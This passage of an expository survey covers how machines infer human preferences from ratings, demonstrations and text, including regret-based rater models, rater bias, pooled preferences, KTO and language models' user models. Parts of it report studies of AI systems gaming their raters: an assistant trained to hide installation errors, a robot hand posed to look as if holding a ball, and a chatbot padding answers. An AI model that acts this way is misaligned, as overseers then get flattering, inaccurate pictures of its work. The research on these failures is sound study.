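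The reward model learns the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible, and can then score outputs that nobody has rated.

The formula assumes that all raters share one reward function, are equally reliable, and make fewer mistakes as the gap in reward between two outputs grows. It also assumes that they judge outputs accurately, including any parts they cannot see or do not understand. These assumptions can fail together. A program that passes every test but deletes the user's files once a year is far worse than one that passes every test and deletes nothing, yet raters who only watch the tests will choose between them at random.

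### One formula for ratings, demonstrations and corrections

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that researchers interpret many other kinds of feedback in the same way. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options:

P(c | R) = exp(β × R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. The *grounding function*, ψ, turns each option into the robot behaviour it stands for.

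| What the person does | Options | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two behaviours | The two on offer | The one they pick |
| Demonstrates a task | Everything they could have demonstrated | The demonstration |
| Pushes a robot's arm to correct it | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned movement, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches a robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The robot staying where it stopped |

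A robot can combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most useful at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were more useful later for settling the details. But combining feedback does not remove a mistake that affects someone's demonstrations and ratings in the same way.

One clear advantage of comparisons over demonstrations is that the machine supplies the options, so its data include everything the person could choose from. When a machine observes the student starting late, its data may not include the fact that the assignment arrived only four weeks before the deadline.

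Jeon and colleagues also justify the formula. If all we know about people is how far their choices fall short of the best option on average, the Boltzmann formula gives the most random pattern of choices that fits. But if we also know that raters lean in a particular direction, the formula leaves that information out.

### Do raters judge results or decisions?

When raters judge behaviour that unfolds over time, such as a robot's movements, they often compare short clips. Most researchers assume that the value of a clip is its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of two clips of a speeding car. One ends just before the car hits a wall, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains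 no damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the decisions in a clip by their *regret*, which is how far they fall short of the best decisions:

regret of a clip = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a))

Here V*(s) is the most reward the driver can expect from state s, Q*(s, a) is the reward they can expect after taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, and the sum runs over the steps in the clip. The probability of preferring one clip to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower regret in place of higher reward.

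Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In the first clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the second it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will split evenly. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the first clip.

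To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. On a typical comparison, the regret model gave a probability of about 57% to the person's choice and the partial return model gave about 54%, so neither was much better than a coin toss. Both models led to near-perfect driving when they had plenty of data, but the regret model did so more often when data was limited. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial return model. Without those comparisons, it led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

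One problem with partial return is that adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change the predicted ratings when the clips are the same length. If a van's reward per step rises from −1 to 1, the difference between two such clips' totals stays the same, even though the van would now earn the most reward by never arriving.

A machine can also go wrong if raters judge decisions but it assumes they are comparing total rewards. The numbers it learns then measure how much worse each action is than the best one, but it treats them as rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is named after this mistake. In the example, driving towards the destination would get 0 and driving away −2. These numbers work well until something changes, such as a barrier closing the road. The van can then push against the barrier for ever and still score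 0, while a detour that begins by driving away scores −2 or lower.

The distinction hardly matters for short chatbot answers, because the two models agree when both outputs start from the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance events. The models differ when raters see only part of a longer task, such as the first hour of a week's programming. Raters who judge decisions must then work out how well the rest could go. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise the best decisions, which is less likely when they know little about the task. Learning from these ratings therefore again requires a theory of how the raters plan, even though they are only watching.

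### What raters cannot see

Raters may also misjudge what has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Boltzmann formula but replaces each output's value with the value the rater expects, given what they can see.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. The installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 6. A failure is worth -2 if the user sees the error and -5 if they don't, because they then carry on as if nothing were wrong. When the log contains no message about the installation, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried to install the software, which is worth 0.

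| What the assistant does | Average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Does not install | 0 | −0.5 |

A reward model trained on this person's ratings will favour hiding the errors. It would stop only if the rater suspected a hidden failure more than 40% of the time. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants on a similar problem, the assistants switched behaviour at exactly the point the calculation predicted.

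Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant gains by making the rater overestimate its work. An assistant can also waste effort proving that it did well, which they call *overjustification*. They compare it to a PhD student who spends all of their weekly hour with their adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the best behaviour does not look best to the raters, whatever does look best must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

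If the machine knows what the rater believes, it can correct for some of this. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where the ordinary method had failed. Accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of these results to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure, so nobody can tell from the ratings how much the rater values each kind of success separately, and a rater who secretly liked the hiding command would have given the same ratings.

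It is also unrealistic to expect a machine to know what a rater believes about every event in a long log. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of a limited number of features:

value to the rater = Σ (how strongly they believe a feature is present) × (how much they value it)

They apply this to an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, where it seemed from the camera's angle to be holding the ball. Raters approved, so the robot learned to put its hand there. If the system had taken into account that the raters believed the hand was holding the ball, it could have learned that they wanted the ball grasped.

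This works only if the raters' beliefs vary enough. Suppose they believe every polished answer is correct and every clumsy one is wrong. Their ratings show only how much they value polish and correctness together. Rating a polished answer that they know is wrong would separate the two. Lang and Forré prove that a machine can sometimes do without the raters' exact features, as long as weighted sums of its own features can reproduce both the raters' features and the raters' beliefs about them. They suggest looking for suitable features inside large language models, but their paper is purely theoretical.

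Raters' beliefs are difficult to infer from their ratings because the same rating can reflect different beliefs and preferences. Someone who approves of the hand in front of the ball may think it is holding the ball, or may not mind where the hand is. Asking the rater whether the hand grasped the ball would resolve this case, but asking would help less with a long computer program that the rater has only skimmed. Lang and Forré cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

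### What raters overlook

Even raters who could see everything may pay attention to only some of it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢ × wᵢ × dᵢ))

where wᵢ is how much the person values feature i and dᵢ is how much more of it A has than B. If βᵢ is 0, the person ignored that feature.

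In one example, someone demonstrates to a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. They keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot looks for signs of this inattention in the demonstrations, then asks the teacher to compare movements that differ mainly in their distance from the person, and tells them to concentrate on that distance. In simulations, correcting the robot's starting assumptions improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the corrected assumptions and the instructions each helped the robot learn what people wanted, and they worked better together.

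Ratings reveal only the product of βᵢ and wᵢ, so a feature someone forgot to consider looks the same as one they don't care about. Merker and colleagues get around this partly by asking a language model which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot then doesn't ask about an apple on the table, but it is relying on the language model's assumption about what people value.

### When raters want different things

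A reward model is usually trained on ratings from many people, without information about who gave which rating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises school students about college. Its customers rate whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families in the United States.

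Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and find hearing about the grant a minor nuisance, worth −1. For the other 20%, it is worth 20. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But 80% of the ratings favor the alternative, so the reward model scores mentioning the grant 1.4 lower, and the chatbot stops doing it. The Bradley–Terry formula treats the split as noise from identical raters who slightly prefer to hear about something else.

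Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair of outputs equally often, the reward model ranks the outputs by their *Borda count*, which is how often each one wins on average against the others. This can differ even from what most raters want. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
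|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model will rank B first, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. If the developers had left out C, A would have ranked first. The majority could also get A ranked first by pretending to prefer C to B, so raters who understand the system may have a reason to lie.

Pooling does little harm if the differences between raters amount to the same kind of random noise for every output, because the learned ranking then usually matches the ranking by average value. In general, however, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from pooled comparisons, even from an unlimited number. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them, even if one answer would pay for their education.

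Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each output instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged chatbot answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. They gave the reward models pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of rating scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings. When they judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the better of their two versions scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time and remained nearly as good at recognising helpful answers.

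A wide range shows that something is missing from the data, but not what. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the same mathematics for raters who have different values and for raters who make mistakes. Developers might look for a compromise if an answer divides raters because they disagree about politics, but if it divides them because half missed an error, developers should side with the other half.

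### Do bad answers count for more than good ones?

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two outputs, so it treats a choice between two excellent answers like a choice between two dangerous ones. According to *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point z₀, and losses count for more. From choices between gambles, Kahneman and Tversky estimated that the typical person values an outcome z at

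(z − z₀)^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for a loss

By this formula, a gain of £10 counts as 7.6 and a loss of £10 as −17.1.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trained language models using a modified version of prospect theory's value function. Their method needs only a label marking each output as good or bad, and takes the model's average output as the reference point. On models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as or better than direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one test, replacing DPO with KTO raised a model's score on a set of maths problems from 40% to 53.5%.

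These results are good evidence that KTO is a useful training method, but weak evidence about whether raters are loss-averse. By default, KTO gives good and bad outputs equal weight. When the numbers of good and bad examples differed, Ethayarajh and colleagues found it best to give the good ones 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. They suggest this is because most tests reward good answers more than they penalise bad ones. The figure of 2.25 also comes from people choosing between sums of money, and someone who reads a poor answer about the French Revolution has not lost anything comparable.

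Comparisons alone cannot show where a rater's reference point is, the point that separates losses from gains. As Ethayarajh and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question leaves all the comparisons unchanged, but it can turn losses into gains. Economists fill the same gap by assuming the value of an anchor action. A label of "good" or "bad" gives some information about the reference point.

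### Why more ratings do not remove a bias

Random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate, but a bias that the raters share does not.

Suppose a short answer is 0.5 better than a long one, but raters unconsciously add 1 to the value of whichever answer is longer. This bias lowers their chance of choosing the short answer from 62% to 38%. After 100 ratings, the reward model's estimate of the 38% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. After 10,000, the margin is about one point, and the model will almost certainly score the long answer higher. Its score measures quality plus length. A chatbot trained to maximise that score can raise it by padding its answers, which is much easier than improving them. A preference for a confident tone, or for answers that agree with the rater, would have the same effect.

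If longer answers get higher ratings, the raters may value detail or length may mislead them, and the ratings fit both explanations equally well. Developers could estimate how much length raises the ratings and subtract it, but this could also remove credit that longer answers deserve, for example for covering more of the question. Developers could also add sentences that say nothing new and check whether the ratings rise. Like a devaluation test for habits, this experiment requires knowing in advance that the extra sentences are worthless to the reader, and some readers like to have a point explained twice.

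Raters may also deliberately depart from their own preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system. They sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm. For instance, a rater might enjoy a sarcastic answer but mark it down because they don't think chatbots should be sarcastic. A model that assumes raters pick what they like would count this rating as an error, although it may be better evidence of the person's values than their enjoyment is.

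### Teaching raters to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change raters' behaviour, rather than look for a better formula as researchers usually do when raters do not fit one. They taught people the rewards in a delivery game like the one Knox and colleagues had used, then tried to make them judge clips by either partial return or regret.

In one experiment, researchers showed people each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling them to use it. Ratings moved towards whichever number was shown, and reward functions learned from these ratings led to near-perfect driving more often. The experiment tested whether people can be influenced at all, since developers who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function.

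In a more practical experiment, they trained one group of ten people to work out regret for themselves and another ten to work out partial return. Both groups' ratings fitted the intended formula better than those of an untrained group. The reward functions learned from the regret group improved, but those learned from the partial return group did comparatively poorly. Getting raters to fit the formula is therefore not enough if the formula discards information about what they want.

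When people trained in the delivery game rated clips from a different game, those trained on partial return still followed it, but those trained on regret did not. The researchers suspect that working out regret in a new game was too tiring, and people in that group did report more trouble concentrating. Changing only the wording of the question is much easier and also moved ratings towards the intended formula, but the effect was statistically significant only for some formulas in some settings.

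In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants what the rewards were, so they could check that a change in the ratings made the learned reward function more accurate. Nobody can check this when people rate answers about how to comfort a friend. If training makes the raters more consistent, the developers will see a better fit, but they won't know whether the raters have become better at expressing what they want or have just learned to apply the developers' rule.

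### Ratings that depend on a forecast

In most ratings of language models, a whole answer counts as a single step. Knox and colleagues point out that the discount factor then has no effect on the ratings that the partial return model predicts. The ratings therefore cannot show how much people care about what happens later, even if the answer is advice they will follow for months.

To rate such advice, people have to predict its consequences, and they can make the same mistakes as when they plan for themselves. Suppose the chatbot offers the student two schedules for a paper that will take five weeks, one starting six weeks before the deadline and the other four. The student thinks the paper will take two weeks, so both schedules seem to leave plenty of time, and they choose the later one because it leaves the next two weeks free. If other students make the same mistake, a reward model trained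 on their ratings will learn to give high scores to schedules that miss the deadline.

The developers could show students how long earlier papers took before asking them to choose. They could also wait and ask for ratings after the deadline, when nobody has to predict anything. Waiting would take at least six weeks per rating, and a student who started late and happened to get an extension might still give the late schedule the top rating.

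## What does a language model assume when it infers a person's goals and character?

The student who gives the late schedule a high rating might also have written in an email, "I always think two weeks will be enough." A language model can read that email, and it has also learned from a huge number of letters, diaries and novels in which somebody underestimates a job, regrets it or makes excuses. Its assumptions about how people act on their wants depend on the patterns in its training text and on how its developers train it afterwards, rather than on a Boltzmann formula or a list of biases that somebody has given it.

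### Guessing who is writing

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in documents by a great many authors. The model can do this better if it can work out what sort of person is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a *persona* as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. We can write the model's prediction as a sum over the personas that might have produced the text:

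P(next | text) = Σ P(next | persona, text) × P(persona | text)

Suppose a language model reads a student's email that begins with an apology for a late draft. At first, the writer is equally likely to be a misjudger, who wants to be on time but underestimates the work, or a relaxed student, who does not mind being late. The next line is "I really thought two weeks would be enough", which misjudgers write in 20% of such emails and relaxed students in 5%. This line raises the probability that the writer is a misjudger from 50% to 80%. If misjudgers go on to ask for help with planning 30% of the time and relaxed students 5% of the time, the chance that this writer will do so rises from 17.5% to 25% (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%).

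Each persona combines goals with a way of acting on them, so it contains both a reward function and a planner. The model never has to separate the two, because it only has to learn which words tend to go together. For example, it can learn that people who write "I really thought" often go on to explain what went wrong.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous version of the formula, in which the writer's hidden state includes emotions, beliefs and goals. The formula holds for any consistent set of probabilities, however the model arrives at them, so it does not show that a model estimates who is writing.

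*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) used a toy encyclopedia to test whether a language model infers what an author believes. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both. Each article listed ten statements that its author believed, without naming the author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average for the first type of author, the network wrote like that type 89% of the time.

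Some evidence suggests that larger models do this too. Andreas describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues with questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully. The figure rose to 58% when the text attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully. It fell below 20% when the text began with conspiracy theories.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a recent model the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David had been pursuing the same job for months and gave Linda a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that to write this, the model has to represent what Linda and David each want and what Linda does not know.

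### What a chatbot estimates about its user

A chatbot could use the same ability on the person it is talking to. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term *user model* for the inferences a language model makes about its user during a conversation. Researchers often look for these inferences with a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal activity, and the better kind of probe was right 94% to 98% of the time.

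*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier that sees only the user's words, and uses no language model, is right 91% to 98% of the time. The probes' accuracy may therefore reflect the wording of the conversation rather than any conclusion the chatbot drew from it. The chatbot may still have a user model, but testing for one would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the answer.

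*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) reports a similar problem with written profiles of people's tastes. The profiles formed neat groups in a model's internal activity, but the groups reflected the profiles' vocabulary. A probe for the genre each person had mostly reviewed was right 44.9% of the time, less than the 53% that always guessing romance would have achieved.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, because they changed a model's estimate of the user and checked whether its answers changed. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user in a conversation. They then learned to compress the model's internal state into 128 numbers that would make a copy of the model give the same answers when they were inserted into it, even though the copy had not seen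 the conversation.

Editing those numbers changed what the model concluded about the user. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits aimed at one attribute changed the model's answer about that attribute 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. The edits were imprecise, since answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income made the model recommend cheaper travel. Holmov and colleagues point out that the model's estimate of the user may be wrong, and their method does not check whether it is.

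### Predicting a writer and helping one

A model can use its estimate of a person to predict what they will write, or to work out what they want and help them. It can predict well without knowing what the person wants, because training to predict text rewards only the total in the persona formula. Suppose relaxed students have learned that supervisors expect an apology, and write exactly the same emails as misjudgers. The model will predict these emails equally well whether it puts the chance that the writer is a misjudger at 10% or at 90%. But a helper should urge a misjudger to start earlier and leave a relaxed student alone.

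Andreas recognised this difficulty. Training text seldom comes with labels for its writers' beliefs and goals, and methods that must infer such hidden causes without labels often infer the wrong ones. Andreas suggested labelling a small number of documents, since even tens of labelled examples had greatly improved programs that learn grammar. This is similar to how Shah and colleagues told the machine what people want in some of the mazes, and it works only if the labels are right.

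Another option is to write the planner down after all and use the language model for only part of the job. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) describes a method of this kind. Slightly simplified, it calculates

P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal, actions)

A planner computes the probability that a person with a given goal would take the observed actions, and a language model computes the probability that someone with that goal and plan would say the observed words. Because the planner is explicit, a researcher can inspect and change its assumption about how people plan.

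### Do models expect people to be rational?

When a model has no explicit planner, researchers have to infer its assumptions from its answers. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five models to predict people's choices in the 9,831 pairs of gambles that Peterson and colleagues had used. They compared the predictions both with what people had chosen and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff:

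| Choices or predictions | Correlation with the payoff rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People's actual choices | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering at once | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning first | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Reasoning step by step hardly improved GPT-4 Turbo's predictions of people's choices, but it moved those predictions much closer to the payoff rule. The table may exaggerate the difference, because the models that reasoned first gave one all-or-nothing answer per problem, while the human data are the shares of people who chose each gamble. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had chosen.

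Their other test comes closer to inferring values. The model sees 47 choices between groups of items, such as sweets, and judges how strongly each choice suggests that the person likes a particular item. For example, someone who takes a red sweet when they could have had a blue and a green one probably likes red more than someone who was offered only the red one. When GPT-4o reasoned first, its ranking of the 47 choices closely matched people's ranking in an earlier experiment, with a correlation of 0.97. It also had a correlation of 0.95 with a calculation that works backwards from the Boltzmann formula. When the items were electric shocks, the correlation with people's rankings fell to 0.87.

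Psychologists had already found that people interpret one another's choices as more rational than they are. The models' inferences therefore matched what people expect of others better than their predictions matched what people do. This could make a chatbot's mistakes about its users hard to notice, because a rater would probably have drawn the same conclusions. The test cannot show how often such conclusions are wrong, since it compares them with other people's judgements and not with what the choosers liked.

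### Are newer models any better?

Several studies since Liu and colleagues' 2024 preference tests have examined how models make their own choices. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro choose between gambles much as a payoff maximiser would, with correlations of 0.86 or higher. The correlation for 360 people was only 0.14, partly because the researchers had chosen gambles on which people tend not to maximise payoff.

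*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) found that 12 recent models, like people, chose the premium version of a product more often when the purchase sounded like a treat. The paper tested a theory that people do this because they start to care more about quality and less about price. The models showed both changes in only 26% of cases.

These studies are weak evidence about what models assume about people, since a strong chess player can still know how beginners play. But models sometimes have trouble setting their own abilities aside. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models told to simulate a weaker student largely kept solving problems as well as before. A tutor with this difficulty might mistake a student's confusion for a lack of effort. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models give more humanlike answers in tasks about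 preferences, but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. The late-starting student's problem is a false belief, which may be the kind of error such a model is least likely to predict.

Studies that test how well models predict people provide more direct evidence. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They compared *base models*, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. The further training almost always made a model worse at predicting people. The effect is small but grew from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5, on a scale where researchers usually call 0.2 small, even though the base models kept improving.

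The loss was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's heuristics and biases from text, and that later training to give correct answers overwrites these. Centaur is an exception because its further training used people's choices.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found more mixed results when they compared base models with versions given further training. They tested 120 such pairs on 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But in games with a single round, and in choices between lotteries, the model with further training usually did better. The researchers think that training on human approval moves a model's predictions towards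 what people ought to do, which makes the predictions more accurate when people behave that way but less accurate when they bluff or retaliate.

A difference in method may explain the apparent conflict between the lottery result and Liu and colleagues' findings. Shapira and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly, without letting them reason first, while Liu and colleagues' models overestimated how rational people are mainly after reasoning.

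Models can also predict biased choices if they have the right information. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot and then make decisions in which people tend to be swayed by how the options are worded or to stick with the current option. Some of these biases were stronger after a more demanding conversation. Models given the conversation and some facts about the person reproduced this pattern, although their accuracy varied between decision problems. The GPT-4 family did better than GPT-5.

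How rational a language model assumes people to be depends on its training, the information it has about the situation, and whether it reasons before it answers, so it has no single rationality parameter that a developer could look up.

### Does human writing contain the missing assumptions?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer who knows everything a person does still needs some idea of what counts as a mistake to infer the person's goals. Human writing is full of such ideas, in phrases like "I regret it", "he couldn't help himself" and "I keep meaning to start earlier". A model that has read enough of this can predict that someone who eats cake and writes "I gave in again" would probably say they were trying to avoid cake. A model that predicts people's writing well has presumably learned many of their shared assumptions about motives without anyone listing them.

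Remarks like these can outweigh a lot of behaviour. For the student who prefers to start early but always starts late, ten late starts favoured the wrong preference by about 148 to 1 when β was 0.5. Suppose that students who prefer an early start are 20 times as likely to write "I wish I'd started sooner" as students who prefer a late one. If two such remarks count as separate evidence, they favour the right preference by 400 to 1, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one after counting the late starts. With β at 5, it would take 17 remarks to outweigh the same ten late starts.

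The argument's weakness is the factor of 20. Writing a remark is an action, so a person's complete policy includes every remark they would ever write. An indifferent planner, which ignores the reward function, can produce the diary as easily as the cake-eating. To conclude from "I regret it" that the person made a mistake, we have to assume that people who write this usually mean it and are usually right about themselves. This assumption is much shorter than a list of human biases and is probably true most of the time, but we cannot establish it from the text.

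A language model learns from text how people attribute desires to themselves and others. Treating those attributions as correct is a separate choice, and sometimes a bad one. Someone may regret selling shares that later went up, although selling was sensible given what they knew. "I'd love to come, but I'm busy" is often just polite. A friend who says "he couldn't help himself" may be making excuses. People also disagree about motives, as the Americans and Indians in Miller's study did, and a model can learn to predict both explanations without learning which is right. If people generally expect too much rationality of one another, as Liu and colleagues' test with the sweets suggests, a model that agrees with them will repeat the error.

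People also correct such judgements in writing. They change their minds about why a friend behaved badly, and psychologists write books about bias. A model could give more weight to the judgements people keep after thinking them over. This might well work better than accepting the most common judgements, but somebody would have to choose that standard, and whether people's own judgements deserve that authority is a separate question.

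A developer can make this choice simply by how they word a question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) sets out a test for models with separate questions about whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and what the model itself would do. A model may have learned a good answer to each question from text. But a developer who wants the model to help someone decide whether to report a colleague still has to choose which answer it should use, and none of the three describes what that person wants.

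### Asking the person

A chatbot can ask people about their goals, while an observer who only sees taxi routes has to infer them. If a student's emails could come from someone who misjudges how long work takes or from someone who is relaxed about deadlines, the chatbot can ask whether finishing late bothers them. Asking is probably better than guessing. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) reports an attempt to use people's reasons, such as a doubt that plant-based ingredients would protect them well enough, to predict whether they would buy certain products. People's own reasons worked best, and reasons simulated by language models often made the predictions worse.

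A helper still has to interpret people's answers. A student who says that a paper will take two weeks is being honest, but a helper that believes them will recommend the late schedule. The student's answer about when they want to finish is probably more reliable than their estimate of how long the work will take, and a helper that treats the two differently is relying on a theory of what people know about themselves.

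Asking people what they want can also affect what they then choose. The demanding conversations in Pilli and Nallur's study were about preferences. For example, the chatbot asked people to compare several musicians, and it described all but the first by reference to earlier ones. A chatbot that asks long, complicated questions about what someone wants could therefore strengthen some of that person's biases just before they choose.

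### Who writes, and for whom

Kang and colleagues argue that a base model's predictions should approach real people's behaviour in writing if the training text is representative. But a group's share of the text can differ a lot from its share of the population. Suppose 10% of late starters enjoy the last-minute rush, and each of them posts about it five times as often as each of the others does. They will then write 36% of the posts, and a model that learns from the posts will greatly overestimate how many late starters enjoy the rush.

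Published writing also tends to make people look better than they are. Liu and colleagues think this may be one reason why models overestimate how rational people are, since editors remove mistakes and faulty reasoning from books and articles. Private writing has a related problem, because people present themselves differently to different readers. A student may be formal and apologetic with a supervisor and joke about the deadline with friends. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* treats this as one persona in two situations, but a chatbot given only the email to the supervisor has to guess how much of the apology is just politeness.

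If a model knows little about someone, it may rely on what it has learned about similar people. Kang and colleagues note that a few demographic facts fit a huge variety of people. They argue that chatbots make stereotyped predictions when told to play a person from a description, and suggest instead giving a base model a sample of the person's own conversation. Binz and colleagues found that giving models facts about each participant, such as age, gender, nationality and education, made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that participant's choices.

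A chatbot that recommends cheaper hotels because a user's wording suggests a low income may be relying on this sort of stereotype. The guess could be useful, since income probably affects people's choice of hotel more than it affects their behavior in most psychology experiments. But it could also be wrong, for example if the user has saved for years for one expensive holiday.

### What later training changes

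People usually talk to chatbots that have had further training, often based on ratings. According to Marks and colleagues, a model first learns from text to simulate many characters, and the further training selects and refines the one that users talk to, the Assistant. They cite evidence that parts of a model's internal activity represent similar concepts before and after this training, which suggests that the model keeps much of what it learned about people. Anthropic, in its summary of the *persona selection model*, adds that longer and more intensive further training might make future models less like personas, and that the amount of such training had already grown substantially in 2025.

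If Marks and colleagues are right, the growing gap that Binz and colleagues measured may exist because further training changed how newer chatbots use their knowledge of people, rather than because they know less. The prediction tests cannot distinguish between these possibilities, since a model would predict people badly whether it had lost its knowledge of human biases or stopped using it.

In either case, ratings add a second set of assumptions to those the model learned from text. Suppose a chatbot has learned that students usually take much longer to write papers than they expect, but raters preferred answers that accepted the user's estimate. If a student expects a paper to take two weeks, the chatbot may then write a two-week plan, even if it internally estimates five. Methods like Holmov and colleagues' might reveal the discrepancy, but they have tested theirs on attributes of the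 user, not on forecasts of how long work will take.

Kang and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of model. In their *tandem model*, a base model writes several things a person might say next, and a model with further training picks the most suitable one without rewriting it. Of the approaches they tried, this was the best overall at simulating people in conversation. A helper could try out different schedules on a student simulated this way before suggesting one. If the simulation is accurate, it will respond to the late schedule with delight, as the real student would.

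## Who decides which choices count as mistakes?

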